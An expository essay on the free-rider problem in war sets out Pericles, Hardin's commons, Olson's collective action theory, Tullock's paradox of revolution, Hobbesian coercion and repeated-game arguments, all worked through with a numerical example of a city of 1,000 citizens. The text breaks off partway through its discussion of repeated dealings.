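# Free-riding and shared defence: can individually rational people sustain a war effort?

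## Overused commons, underfunded defence and the prisoner's dilemma

The free-rider problem in war is the difficulty of getting people to contribute to a defence that protects them whether they contribute or not. Each person seems to do best by leaving the effort to others, but if everyone does so, the country falls. One of the earliest statements of the problem is in Thucydides' *History of the Peloponnesian War* (Richard Crawley's translation, published in 1914), in a speech that the Athenian statesman Pericles gives in 432 BC, shortly before Athens went to war with a league of cities under Sparta. Pericles told the Athenians that the league had no single council. Every member had an equal vote and pursued its own ends, and when the members did meet, they spent most of the time on their own business. "Meanwhile each fancies that no harm will come of his neglect" and supposes that somebody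 else will see to things. Because they all think this separately, "the common cause imperceptibly decays".

Pericles wanted the Athenians to choose war, so he had good reason to make the enemy look weak. The league he was describing eventually won, in 404 BC, with the help of Persian money. His remark is more useful as a description of a pressure that any common effort has to overcome than as a forecast. He also saw that people can hold back more than one kind of contribution. He thought farmers would rather risk their bodies than their savings, because they expected to survive the war but were less sure that their money would last.

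A war effort, broadly defined, is everything a community contributes to a war: fighting, work, taxes, loans and goods given up. Free-riding on it means enjoying the protection while contributing nothing, or less than one would if others did not provide it. There are four main answers to the old question of whether people can sustain a war effort when each does what is individually rational, meaning best for the person choosing. Some writers think the state has to force people to contribute. A second group relies on repeated dealings, in which people can reward and punish each other, and a third relies on loyalty. A fourth group thinks the argument for not contributing rests on a mistaken theory of rational choice.

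### The pasture

The best-known modern version of the argument is *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), in which the biologist Garrett Hardin describes a pasture open to all. Tribal wars, poaching and disease may keep people and animals few enough for the grass to last for centuries. Once society becomes stable, however, the herds grow to the limit of what the land can support. Each herdsman then considers whether to add one more animal. He would keep all the proceeds from selling it, a gain Hardin put at nearly +1, but he would bear only a fraction of the −1 loss from overgrazing, because all the herdsmen share it. He therefore adds the animal, and since every other herdsman reasons the same way, they keep adding animals until they ruin the pasture.

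In Hardin's example, an extra animal earns its owner 1 and does 1 of damage shared among all the herdsmen, so the village breaks even. For the village to end up worse off, the damage has to be larger than the gain. Suppose ten herdsmen share a pasture that is already full, and each further animal earns its owner 1 but reduces the total value of all the herds by 2. The owner bears a tenth of that damage, 0.2, and gains 0.8 overall. His nine neighbours lose 0.2 each, or 1.8 in all, so the village loses 1. If all ten add an animal, each man gains 1 and loses 0.2 ten times over, which leaves him 1 worse off. A herdsman who foresees this is still 0.8 better off adding his animal, whatever the other nine do.

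Hardin took the cattle example from William Forster Lloyd, a professor of political economy at Oxford who published two lectures on population in 1833. In *The Banality of the Commons*, the legal historian Stuart Banner (2018) finds that it was the last of three examples in those lectures. Lloyd started with two people who agree to work together and split the proceeds. Each gets only half of what his extra effort produces and bears only half the loss if he slacks off, so he has half the motive he would have if he worked alone. The motive weakens in proportion as more partners join, until in a multitude it has "no force whatever". Lloyd's second example was a common purse, from which a man spends a guinea with as little thought as he would give to half a guinea of his own, and his third was the common field. The first example is the most useful for studying war, because joint labour, like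 a war effort, fails when people do too little.

Lloyd wanted to correct Thomas Malthus, who had blamed overpopulation on passion overcoming reason. Lloyd replied that each man may foresee the consequences of his actions perfectly well and still behave as though he could not, so the fault may lie in how society is arranged. This matters for war too, because the argument does not require anyone to be stupid or deluded. The idea was not especially new even then. Banner traces complaints about common property back through English farming manuals to Aquinas and Aristotle, and suggests that Hardin's most important contribution may have been the name "tragedy of the commons".

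Hardin was also writing about population, and the pasture takes up only a few paragraphs of the essay, which opens with the nuclear arms race. Hardin quotes the scientists J.B. Wiesner and H.F. York, who saw both sides facing "steadily increasing military power and steadily decreasing national security" and thought the dilemma had no technical solution. He left open whether they were right and borrowed only the idea of a problem that no invention can solve. Still, the arms race is fairly similar to his pasture. A state that builds more weapons keeps whatever safety they bring and imposes the added danger on its rival, so states arm too much. Free-riding raises the opposite worry, that citizens within each state will contribute too little to its defence.

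Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". This included parking meters and fines as well as outright bans. His plainest example was tax, which people grumble about but accept as compulsory because a voluntary system would favour those without a conscience. He distrusted appeals to conscience for two reasons. First, someone who hears such an appeal also hears an unintended message, that others will think him a simpleton if he holds back while they help themselves. Second, Hardin thought that people who heed appeals to have fewer children will leave fewer descendants, so in the long run fewer people will heed them. This argument requires children to get their conscience from their parents, whether through upbringing or genes. Charles Galton Darwin, from whom Hardin took the argument, thought the process might take hundreds of generations,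 so it is little help in deciding what a besieged city should do now.

In a later encyclopedia entry, Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin limited his claim of inevitable ruin to an "unmanaged" commons. This was a large concession, because the political scientist Elinor Ostrom had by then described commons that their users managed without the state or private owners. He added that one selfish user can be enough to start the decline, because some of the others see that they are losing out and stop holding back.

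### Why a defended country is not a pasture

Economists call an open pasture a common-pool resource because nobody can keep a neighbour's cows out, and grass that one cow eats is gone for the next. Defence is like the pasture only in that nobody can be excluded. An army that holds the frontier protects even the households that don't pay, but one household's safety takes nothing away from another's. This makes defence a public good, which benefits everyone in a group whether or not they paid for it, and which one person can use without leaving less for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* entry treats defence as a paradigm case. Users can ruin a commons by taking too much from it, whereas the danger with a public good is that too few people will provide it.

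Each person makes the same kind of calculation in both cases. The herdsman receives the whole price of his extra cow and bears a tenth of the damage. In a city of a thousand, the citizen who goes to defend the walls bears all the danger to himself and receives a thousandth of the good he does. The philosopher Garrett Cullity, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Free Rider Problem* (2025), counts both as free-rider problems but distinguishes them by what people must do. Users of the pasture must hold back, while people who volunteer for military service, his own example, must give something up for a good that would not otherwise exist.

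The analogy fails at several points, some of which affect the choice of remedy. Villagers can divide a pasture into private fields, so that each owner bears all the damage his own cattle do, but they cannot divide the defence of a frontier in this way. Hardin saw the same problem with air and water, which nobody can fence, and recommended laws and taxes for them instead. Of his two remedies, private property and coercion, only coercion applies to war.

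Adding people also has a different effect. One more herdsman makes the pasture worse for everyone already on it, whereas one more resident leaves the others as safe as they were and may pay a share of the cost of defence. A herdsman who does nothing harms nobody, but a citizen who does nothing in a war is already free-riding. The herdsman's restraint costs him the profit on a cow, while contributing to the war could get the citizen killed. Villages that have kept their pastures green for centuries are therefore encouraging but rather weak evidence that people can sustain a war effort.

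The line between the two kinds of good is not always clear. Food in a besieged city can be used up as easily as grass on a common, and a garrison can't guard two gates at once. But the city's survival is very close to a pure public good.

### A city of 1,000 citizens

Suppose an enemy threatens a city of 1,000 citizens. The city's chance of survival rises by 0.1 percentage points for each citizen who fights, from 0% if nobody does to 100% if everybody does. The city's survival is worth 100 to each citizen, whether or not they fought. Fighting leaves a citizen worse off by 10, through danger, wounds and lost income.

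A citizen who decides to fight adds a thousandth to the chance that every citizen gets something worth 100 to them. That added chance is worth 0.1 to the fighter, who loses 10 by fighting and so is 9.9 worse off. It is also worth 0.1 to each of the other 999 citizens, so the city as a whole gains 100 and loses only the fighter's 10. If *k* citizens fight, each person at home can expect 0.1 × *k*, and each fighter can expect 10 less.

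| Other citizens who fight | Result for a citizen who fights | Result for a citizen who stays home |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −9.9 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 500 | 40.1 | 50 |
| 999 | 90 | 99.9 |

Staying home is better by 9.9 in every row. Yet each citizen gets 90 if everyone fights and 0 if no one does.

Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, call this a prisoner's dilemma. In such a game, each player does best by not cooperating, whatever the others do, yet all do better if all cooperate than if none do. The name comes from a story about two robbers. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry, the police can prove only a car theft and make each robber the same offer. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten years. If both confess, they serve five years each, and if both keep silent, two. Each does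 better by confessing whatever the other does, so both serve five years when they could have served two. According to the same encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, the researchers Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a game with these payoffs a hundred times in a row in early 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the prison sentences to make the idea easier for an audience of psychologists.

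Promising each other silence beforehand does not help the robbers, because a robber who trusts the promise has even more to gain by breaking it. The city has the same problem. Even if its assembly voted unanimously that everyone must fight, and every citizen sincerely wanted the motion to pass, each would still be 9.9 better off staying home when the day came to fight.

Two more terms help to describe what has gone wrong. A Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of choices from which nobody gains by changing their own choice alone. The city with no fighters is in one, since a citizen who went to the walls alone would drop from 0 to −9.9. The city in which everyone fights is not, since anyone who slipped home would rise from 90 to 99.9. In fact the city has no other equilibrium than the one in which nobody fights: wherever somebody is fighting, that person gains by stopping.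 (Nobody is free-riding at that point, as there is no defence left to ride on.)

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. It is named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who set out a version of the free-rider problem in 1916. Going from no fighters to 1,000 is a Pareto improvement because it raises every citizen's payoff from 0 to 90, but no citizen can bring it about alone. Once more than 100 citizens are fighting, even the fighters are better off than if nobody had fought, though they may resent the people who stay at home. With 500 fighters, for example, each fighter gets 40 and everyone else gets 50.

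Thucydides has Pericles speak of those who fancy that no harm will come of their neglect. In this example, a citizen who believes this is wrong about the city, which loses 100 when he stays away, but nearly right about himself, since his share of that loss is 0.1. Explaining the harm to him more clearly would not change his calculation. But Pericles was speaking of allied states, each of which supplied much more than a thousandth of the league's strength, so a large member that believed this would have been much further from the truth.

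Group size makes a great difference here, as David Hume had noticed by 1740. Hume wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow because each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, but that a thousand people could never manage it. The same applies to a smaller city, if it still survives for certain when everyone fights. In a hamlet of five, each fighter adds 20 percentage points to the chance of survival. He gains 20 from this and loses 10 by fighting, so even a wholly selfish resident fights. With ten residents the gain only equals the loss, and with more than ten it is smaller. The economist Mancur Olson later built a theory of groups on this effect.

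The example is deliberately simple. Its most doubtful assumption is that every fighter adds the same amount, since a wall may need 600 defenders and be lost with 500. The philosopher Luc Bovens argues that the older stories of common ruin, in Aristotle, Hume and a sixteenth-century Indian source, fit a voting game better than a prisoner's dilemma. In a voting game, a contribution matters only when it changes the outcome. If fighting is best for each citizen once enough others fight, the citizens are in what game theorists call an assurance game, which is much easier to escape. The example also leaves out punishment, affection between neighbours and the prospect of future dealings.

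### Three senses of "individually rational"

In the city, staying at home is individually rational if "individually rational" means best for the person choosing. But "best" can mean several things, and many disputes about free-riding come from people using the word in different senses.

The strictest meaning is narrow self-interest, which counts only the chooser's own life, body and property. The 100 and the 10 measure those. On this reading the citizen should stay at home unless the consequences of doing so change, for example because a law punishes deserters or a neighbour will refuse to help next year. People who think that coercion or repeated dealings can sustain a war effort usually grant that citizens are selfish in this sense, and try to show that they will fight once the consequences are different.

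Game theorists use "rational" in a wider sense. A player's payoffs are supposed to reflect everything the player cares about, so a soldier who would rather be wounded than let friends down is no less rational than one who runs. The argument from loyalty uses this sense. If citizens care enough about one another, the numbers in the table are not their real payoffs, and they may not be in a prisoner's dilemma. But unselfish people can still face one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on game theory describes two hypothetical Mother Teresas who are trapped in the dilemma because one is devoted to the children of Calcutta and the other to the children of Bogotá. Similarly, two generals who each care only about the people of their own province could both keep back troops that would have saved both provinces at a joint front.

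Other motives discourage people from contributing. Cullity, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on free riders, describes people's dislike of being a "sucker", which can lead them to refuse a contribution that would have left them better off, because others would get a free ride on it. So anyone who uses the wider sense has to find out what people actually value. A theorist who infers that a soldier valued fighting from the fact that he fought can't then use that value to explain why he fought.

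In the remaining sense, a rational person chooses the best policy in advance and then carries it out. Before the enemy arrives, a citizen can ask which rule would be best for everyone in their position to follow. If they all follow "fight when the city is attacked", each gets 90, and if they all follow "stay at home", each gets 0. On this view the rational citizen fights, even though on the morning of the attack staying at home would still leave them 9.9 better off. Many philosophers, especially followers of Kant, find something like this natural, but most game theorists do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on game theory replies that people who reason this way are really proposing to escape the dilemma by "turning themselves into different agents".

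The policy view looks strongest in two special cases, replicas and transparency, which each have a section in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the prisoner's dilemma. Replicas think exactly alike, so they all make the same decision, and a citizen among them is in effect choosing between 90 and 0. Transparent people can see how the others are disposed to act. If they will fight only beside those who are ready to fight, then being ready to fight is in each person's selfish interest. A thousand frightened citizens are not replicas and are at best partly transparent, so defenders of the policy view have to say how much of their argument still applies to them.

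## The argument that self-interested people must be made to fight

Writers who think a war effort needs coercion or pay usually begin by assuming that people are narrowly self-interested. A standard illustration is a soldier waiting in a line of battle. Speakers in Plato's *Laches* and *Symposium* recall the Athenian retreat at Delium, where the Boeotians won in 424 BC, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on game theory uses the episode to set out the argument. If the line is going to hold, it will almost certainly hold without him, so by staying he risks death or a wound for nothing. If it is going to break, staying is just as pointless and even more dangerous. Either way he does better to run.

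Every other soldier is in the same position, and each can see that the others may reason as he does. He has more reason to run if he fears that they will, and they need him less if he can trust them to stand. The whole line may flee before the enemy reaches it, because even a brave man may see no point in dying alone after the rest have gone.

According to the encyclopedia entry, this reading of Plato is probably anachronistic, and the dialogues support this. Laches and Alcibiades, who were both at Delium, praise Socrates for withdrawing calmly. Laches thinks Athens would have avoided the disaster if the others had been like Socrates. Alcibiades says that pursuers tend to leave such a man alone and chase those who bolt, so if he was right, running was not even the safest thing to do.

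The economist David Friedman (1984) makes the same argument in *The Economics of War*, using the example of a line of spearmen facing a cavalry charge. If the others stand and win, some of them die, but a man who runs survives. If they stand and lose, they slow the horsemen down and give him a head start. If they all run, whoever goes first has the best chance. Friedman also considers a possibility that the soldier at Delium ignores, that one man's choice might decide the battle. Staying could then be in his interest, but in a large army he has little reason to expect this.

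### Why large groups fail and small ones may not

The economist Mancur Olson turned this kind of reasoning into a general theory in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that if the members of a large group are all rational and self-interested, they will not voluntarily act on their common interest, even when they agree unanimously about what they want and how to get it. Social scientists had often assumed that people who share an interest will act together to pursue it, much as one person pursues his own. Olson compared the members of a large group to the firms in a competitive industry. All the firms would gain from a higher price, and they could raise it by all selling less, but each is too small to affect the price and so sells as much as it profitably can.

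Olson expected critics to object that people don't treat a cause they believe in like a market. He therefore tested the theory on the national state, which can appeal to patriotism and often to a shared language or religion, and which provides law and order that everyone needs. Yet he wrote that no major state in modern history had supported itself through voluntary contributions. States have to tax because defence, police and courts are public goods. That record is good evidence that voluntary contributions don't raise enough money, but weaker evidence that citizens are selfish, because people who would gladly pay their share if everyone else did might also want a compulsory tax.

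Olson sorted groups by how much difference one member makes. In a "privileged" group, at least one member gains so much from the common good that he would provide it even if he had to bear the whole burden himself. The hamlet of five is privileged because each resident gains 20 by fighting and loses 10. In a "latent" group, such as the city of 1,000, no member's contribution makes a noticeable difference to anyone else. "Intermediate" groups fall between the two. Nobody in them would act alone, but people notice when someone stops contributing and may stop in turn. Olson thought these groups might or might not provide the good.

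Whether a selfish person will fight depends on his stake as well as the size of the group, and some members may have far more at stake than others. Each fighter raises the city's chance of survival by a thousandth, so a citizen who valued its survival at more than 10,000, instead of 100, would fight for purely selfish reasons. A king who expects to lose his throne if the city falls might be one. Olson noticed that in small, unequal groups the members with the most at stake tend to bear more than their share of the burden, and he later applied this idea to alliances.

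Olson's reasoning suggests that the citizens could not solve this problem by pledging to fight only if the others pledge too. He answered a critic's similar proposal in a footnote. If the plan can go ahead with a few pledges missing, each citizen can withhold his own and rely on the rest. If it needs every pledge, any citizen can refuse until the others buy him off. Since all of them can try this, Olson saw no likelihood that they would ever get the good they wanted.

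In his view, moving a latent group to act takes a selective incentive, meaning a reward or penalty that falls only on those who contribute or only on those who do not. A soldier's wage or a fine for absentees can serve as one, but the city's safety can't, because shirkers enjoy it too. The incentive has to be worth more to each person than what he loses by contributing. A wage of 5 would not raise an army, because each citizen loses 9.9 by fighting.

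Social rewards, such as acceptance by the group, can also serve as incentives, alongside wages and fines. In *Revolutions and rational choice*, a survey of fifty years of work on why people rebel, Courtois, Nessah and Tazdaït (2024) note that Olson recognised such rewards but thought they worked only where members meet face to face. An army is a large group, but a soldier spends much of his time with a few comrades who know him well, so this limit may matter less in war than for a national lobby.

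### The dispute over group size

Olson concluded that the larger a group is, the less it will further its common interests. But a thousand people who each give a little can outdo ten who each give a lot. The economists Esteban and Ray, in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (2001), point to the maxim "divide and conquer". If small groups were generally more effective, a ruler who divided his opponents would strengthen them.

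In Esteban and Ray's model, several groups compete for a prize and each member chooses how much effort to give. Each additional unit of effort is harder to give than the last, as a fifth evening of work in a week is harder than the first. Esteban and Ray accept that people tend to give less in larger groups, but deny that the group's total effort must fall.

The hardest case for a large group is a prize that its members have to divide, like plunder. Suppose the burden of each further hour of effort rises in proportion to the hours a member has already given, which makes his total burden a quadratic function of his hours. If the group doubles in size, his share of the plunder halves, so he gives about half as many hours and the group's total stays about the same. If the burden of an hour rises faster than this, he cuts back by less than half, and the larger group gives more in total. This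 arithmetic leaves out competition between groups. Esteban and Ray include it and find that larger groups are more effective whenever the total burden rises at least as steeply as a quadratic, however private the prize. If the burden rises less steeply, the same holds as long as the prize is public enough.

Esteban and Ray's result fits some parts of a war effort better than others. People can dig ditches, collect scrap or lend money in small amounts, and the first hour or coin is only a small sacrifice. Fighting is closer to all-or-nothing. In the city, a citizen who fights loses 10 from the start, so no selfish citizen contributes even a little. Esteban and Ray also agree that free-riding typically keeps effort below the level that would be best for the group, even when the group is large.

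The comparison between the city and the hamlet has a related weakness, because it assumes that five defenders would make the hamlet safe while the city needs 1,000. Suppose the same enemy army arrives at both places, and it takes 1,000 defenders to be sure of stopping it. Each resident of the hamlet then adds only 0.1 percentage points to the chance of success, just as a citizen does, and stays at home too. Even if all five fought, they would have only a 0.5% chance. A small group can more easily get its members to contribute when the task is also small.

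### Rebellion, where no state can compel anyone

Rebels have to sustain a war effort without a state behind them, which makes rebellion a useful test of the theory. The economist Gordon Tullock (1971), in *The paradox of revolution*, applied Olson's argument to it, and Courtois and colleagues give a simplified version of the model. A would-be rebel thinks the rebellion may win easily, may lose badly, or may be so finely balanced that he decides the outcome. Let *V* be what victory is worth to him, *C* the expected cost of joining, *p*₁ the chance of an easy win and *p*₂ the chance that he is decisive. If he joins, he can expect (*p*₁ + *p*₂)*V* − *C*. If he stays at home, he can expect *p*₁*V*, since he enjoys an easy victory without having helped. Joining therefore changes his prospects by

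*p*₂*V* − *C*.

The chance of an easy win no longer appears in the formula, so confidence in victory gives him no reason to join. With the city's numbers and a one in a thousand chance of being decisive, it gives the same loss of 9.9 as before.

Tullock inferred that people who do join must be after something else. His model includes private rewards for rebels who win and some entertainment value, since he thought people would take mild risks for fun. According to Apolte (2015), in *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Dictatorship and Revolution*, Tullock therefore expected a dictator to have far more to fear from his own high officials than from the public, because an official can make a real difference and can hope for a government post afterwards. He expected coups to be the rule, even if the winners later tell stories about a popular rising.

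Courtois and colleagues describe the paradox as sound reasoning to a conclusion that history contradicts, because vast numbers of people have taken part in revolutions. Apolte thinks Tullock overlooked how protest can spread when protesters have fairly little to lose. Some people protest just to express what they feel. As more of them do so, the government becomes less likely to survive and punish them, so more cautious people join in. The regime may then collapse even though few of the protesters set out to bring it down.

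Strictly, then, it is false that large groups never act without force or pay. The weaker claim that it is hard to get them to act without either still holds, and it is most convincing where taking part is dangerous from the start, as in a line of battle.

### How rulers and commanders change the payoffs

If people won't fight because staying at home is better for them, a ruler can try to make staying at home worse. Thomas Hobbes built a theory of government on this idea in *Leviathan* (1651). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with two neighbours who promise to help build each other's houses. The one whose house they finish first gains by breaking his promise. Each can foresee this and has reason to fear that the other will take by force what he failed to get by agreement, so each is tempted to strike first. Hobbes's solution was a government that punishes promise-breakers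 severely enough that keeping a promise is the better choice. An army that threatens to shoot deserters uses the same logic. Hobbes also argued that a single ruler must hold undivided power, but few political theorists now accept every step of that argument.

War is an awkward case for Hobbes because, in his theory, subjects obey the ruler to stay alive. He allowed that men who run from battle out of fear act dishonourably but not unjustly. But he held that soldiers who had enlisted or taken pay were obliged to fight, as was everyone who could bear arms in an emergency when the state needed them all.

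Tullock later returned to the subject with Geoffrey Brennan in *An economic theory of military tactics* (Brennan and Tullock, 1982), subtitled "methodological individualism at war", which treats an army as individuals with their own interests. Friedman explains what this means for a general. The general and the soldier both want to win, and both want the two of them to survive, but each puts more weight on his own survival. A sensible general may therefore give an order that a sensible soldier disobeys. The general's task is to make it in his own soldiers' interest to fight and, if possible, in the enemy's interest to run. He need not destroy an enemy unit if he can put its members in a position where each is better off leaving.

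One way to keep soldiers fighting is to remove their means of retreat. The usual example is Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred Spaniards. In the encyclopedia's version, he burned his ships in full view of the Aztecs, leaving his men no choice but to fight, and the Aztecs were so discouraged by his confidence that they withdrew and gave him an easy victory.

Whether Cortés burned his ships is disputed. He wrote that he had run them aground on the pretext that they were no longer seaworthy. He did this months before he reached the Aztec capital, when some of his men wanted to sail back to Cuba. The Aztecs drove him out of the capital in 1520, inflicting heavy losses, and he took it only in 1521, after a long siege and with the help of many indigenous allies. The example still shows that a man who can't sail home has less to gain by refusing to fight, but it doesn't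 show that removing the means of retreat frightens the enemy away. A soldier with no escape can still hang back and let others fight, and if the army loses, as Friedman points out, everyone dies.

States have more often used conscription, execution, pay and plunder. Conscription attaches a penalty to staying at home, and execution is the most severe one. Conscription also makes shirkers easier to find, because officials with a list of names can see who is missing.

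A city can instead make fighting more attractive by paying its soldiers. A wage of just over 9.9 would get every citizen in the example to fight. If the city raised the money by taxing everyone the same amount, each citizen would still end up with 90. But a selfish citizen won't volunteer to pay tax any more than he would volunteer to fight, so the city still has to coerce its taxpayers. Plunder avoids this problem because the enemy pays. But soldiers can collect it only if they win, and people defending their own city may find little to loot.

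A penalty for one kind of shirking may also push soldiers towards another. *Niall Ferguson's Political Economy Approach to Prisoner Taking and Prisoner Killing* (Dollery and Parsons, 2007) discusses Ferguson's list of a soldier's options before a battle: fight, desert, mutiny, injure himself or surrender. A soldier thinking of surrender has to consider whether the enemy will kill him when he gives himself up, and whether his own side will shoot him for trying. The encyclopedia describes a related calculation in Shakespeare's *Henry V*, where the king has his French prisoners killed in full view of the enemy at Agincourt. Whatever Henry's reasons, his own men could now expect the same treatment if they lost, so they had less reason to surrender.

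### How large the penalty has to be

A threat of punishment will make a selfish citizen fight if the chance of punishment multiplied by its severity exceeds the 9.9 he gains by staying home.

| Chance of punishing a shirker | The penalty must cost him more than |
|---|---|
| 100% | 9.9 |
| 50% | 19.8 |
| 10% | 99 |
| 1% | 990 |

If a shirker has a 10% chance of being caught, the penalty has to be about as bad for him as the fall of the city, which is a loss of 100 for each citizen. Raising the chance of catching shirkers is often easier than finding a worse punishment. Friedman suggests that this explains the bright uniforms and rigid formations of the eighteenth-century British army, which let officers see whether anyone was starting to run. He is not a specialist in the period and offers this only as a plausible explanation.

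The threat of execution keeps selfish soldiers fighting only if running is roughly as likely to kill them as fighting is. Suppose that a citizen values his life at 200 and that nothing else about fighting bothers him. If fighting carries a 5% risk of death, his expected loss is 10, and the city can deter him from running with a chance of execution just under 5%. If he has to join an assault that will kill half the attackers, his expected loss is 100, and the chance of execution has to be about 50%.

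All these figures assume that the city can punish shirkers whether it wins or loses. Friedman points out that a commander's threat to hang runaways after the battle works only if he is likely to still have an army. Suppose a shirker faces a 50% chance of a penalty of 40 if the city survives, and no penalty if it falls. If everyone else fights, survival is almost certain, so the expected penalty is about 20 and he does better to fight. If only 300 others fight, the city has a 30% chance of survival, so the expected penalty is 6 and he does better to stay at home.

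With the penalty, each selfish citizen wants to fight if more than 495 others do, and to stay at home if fewer do. The city now has an equilibrium in which everyone fights as well as one in which nobody does. The penalty has turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, and citizens have to guess what the others will do.

This may partly explain why some generals keep winning. Friedman argues that soldiers who have seen their commander win expect him to win again, so they think it prudent not to run, and because nobody runs, he does win. After a few defeats, though, soldiers may stop believing that anyone will be left to punish them for running, and the threat weakens when the commander most needs it.

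### Who makes the enforcers enforce?

A commander who can't wait until after the battle to punish deserters can place a second line of soldiers behind the first, with orders to kill anyone who runs. Friedman notes that this ties up a large part of the army. And if the enemy kills the whole first line, the second runs away, unless there is a third line to kill those who run. The same problem arises with police and tax collectors, who spend time and may face danger when they punish a shirker, while the benefit goes to the whole city. Economists call the temptation to leave this work to others the second-order free-rider problem.

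One reply is that a city can usually hire men to enforce service for less than it would have to pay them to fight. If a man would guard the rear for just over 1 but fight only for more than 10, the city can hire 50 guards for little more than 50 in total. Officers can also watch 50 guards more easily than 1,000 soldiers. This makes the problem smaller, but somebody still has to watch the officers.

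Another reply is that rulers have their own reasons to provide for defence. In a passage that Olson quotes, David Hume argues that magistrates have an immediate interest in the good of any considerable part of their subjects. He lists disciplined armies alongside bridges and harbours among the things governments provide. In the running example, a ruler with a large enough stake in the city's survival would benefit from paying people to fight. If he valued its survival at 12,000, he would gain 12 from each extra fighter. He could pay each man 10, enough to make him fight, and still gain 2.

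People can be made to fight without someone at the top whom everyone else fears. A guard may shoot runaways because he expects the other guards to report him if he doesn't, and they may obey for the same reason. This can keep everyone obeying as long as each person believes that most of the others will too, but it can fail quickly once they stop believing that.

### Why would selfish citizens create a coercive body?

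It is harder to explain where the enforcers come from. A body that makes everyone defend the city is itself a public good, and somebody has to found it. The social theorist Jon Elster raised this objection to selective incentives, and Courtois and colleagues call it the "first-mover paradox". Incentives require an organised group to hand them out, but the first members of that group must have taken on the burdens and risks of organising it with nobody to reward them.

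Samuel Popkin's 1979 study of Vietnamese peasants illustrates both the strength of the incentive theory and this gap in it. Courtois and colleagues describe how movements such as the communist-led Viet Minh won recruits by representing peasants in court and helping to reduce their rents. Only those who joined received these benefits.

Popkin also considered why peasants in two central provinces revolted in 1930–31. An even worse famine had killed thirty thousand people in the same area at the turn of the century without causing widespread protest. He thought the difference was organisation, since by 1930 there were more than three hundred Communists to provide it. But he did not explain how the organisations overcame free-riding among their own founders.

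People who start a movement may expect a special reward. The political scientist Douglas Van Belle argued that they gain prestige and influence that later recruits do not. Courtois and colleagues reply that wanting the benefits of leadership doesn't explain how someone becomes a leader. Some revolutionaries also seem to have expected no such benefits. In January 1917 Lenin told an audience in Zurich that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles of the coming revolution. He took power later that year, but he is unlikely to have expected to when he spoke.

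A city that already has an assembly and a police force is in a better position. Suppose the assembly votes on a law that everyone must fight, with a 50% chance of a penalty of 25 for anyone who refuses. A citizen who supports the law has to fight only if it passes, when everyone else is bound by it too. His payoff is 90 if it passes and 0 if it fails, so he can vote for it out of self-interest. This is Hardin's mutual coercion applied to war, and unlike a resolution without penalties, it changes the payoffs. The argument shows how an existing state could extend its powers to war, but it assumes that someone will count the votes and enforce the penalties.

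Citizens don't always create the government that coerces them. A conqueror who lives off a city's taxes has a strong interest in keeping other conquerors out, and he may bring his own guards. There is then no need to explain why the citizens would set up a government, but they may not get much from the one they have.

In *National Defense and the Public-Goods Problem*, Hummel and Lavoie (1994) distinguish protecting people's lives, property and liberty from protecting the state and its territory, both of which can be called "national defence". They argue that even in a clearly defensive war, states often sacrifice their subjects to save themselves, through conscription, heavy taxation and the suppression of dissent. In the example, each citizen gets 90 if the authorities make everyone defend the city. If the authorities then send the same army on foreign campaigns, each of which leaves each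 citizen 10 worse off, nine campaigns will cancel the whole gain.

Citizens who try to prevent this face Olson's problem again, since everyone benefits when a bad policy ends, whether or not they campaigned against it. So coercion may solve the free-rider problem in defence but leave citizens with another in controlling the government. Hummel and Lavoie also think people overcome free-riding all the time, and that economists fail to explain this because they exaggerate how narrowly self-interested people are and study artificially static prisoner's dilemmas.

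People who campaign against a tax may not be willing to face a cavalry charge, so their campaigning does not refute the case for coercion in battle. But defenders of that case partly concede the second point when they say that guards keep one another in line, because this depends on the guards continuing to deal with each other and being able to punish each other later.

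## The argument from repeated dealings and mutual punishment

The city of 1,000 has so far faced only one attack, and only the state could punish a citizen afterwards for staying at home. But cities with enemies usually face them more than once. The second answer to the free-rider problem is that even selfish people can make one another fight without a sovereign if they will need one another again and can see who stayed at home.

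### The next campaign

Suppose the enemy attacks every summer. The payoffs are the same as before, except that the 100 is now a citizen's gain from being safe until the next attack. Suppose also that each citizen fights as long as everyone has fought in every earlier campaign, but never fights again once anyone has stayed at home. This is a severe form of conditional cooperation, in which people do their part only if others have done theirs.

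Let *d* be the weight a citizen gives to the next campaign compared with this one. It is below 1 if he is impatient, if he may be dead by next summer, or if there may be no next campaign. If everyone always fights, he gets 90 now, 90*d* next summer, 90*d*² the summer after and so on, which adds up to 90/(1 − *d*). If he stays at home this summer he gets 99.9, but the defence then collapses for good and he gets nothing more. He therefore does at least as well by fighting if

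90/(1 − *d*) ≥ 99.9.

This is true whenever *d* is at least about 0.1. Even a citizen who cares ten times as much about this summer as about the next will fight, because refusing would save him 9.9 once and lose him 90 every summer afterwards.

The example is a case of the folk theorem, so called because it was widely known among game theorists before anyone published a proof. Roughly, if the same players keep meeting, can see what each of them has done, and care enough about the future, they can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than he could secure if all the others turned against him. A citizen can always secure 0 by staying at home, so an outcome in which everyone fights and gets 90 qualifies.

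Repeated dealings can also sustain many other outcomes. The same 500 citizens could fight every summer and get 40 each while the other 500 stay at home and get 50, because even the fighters would be worse off if they brought the arrangement down. And if nobody expects anyone else to fight, nobody fights, however often the enemy comes. So the theorem shows that selfish citizens could defend their city, but not that they would.

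The citizens also have to be unsure when the attacks will end. If they all know the fifth campaign will be the last, nobody has anything to lose by missing it, so nobody fights in it. Then nobody has anything to lose by missing the fourth either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier campaign, so nobody fights in any of them.

### Why patience is the easy part

A weight of 0.1 is so low that impatience is unlikely to keep people from fighting. The harder conditions to meet are that citizens can see who shirked and that they believe the threat of punishment.

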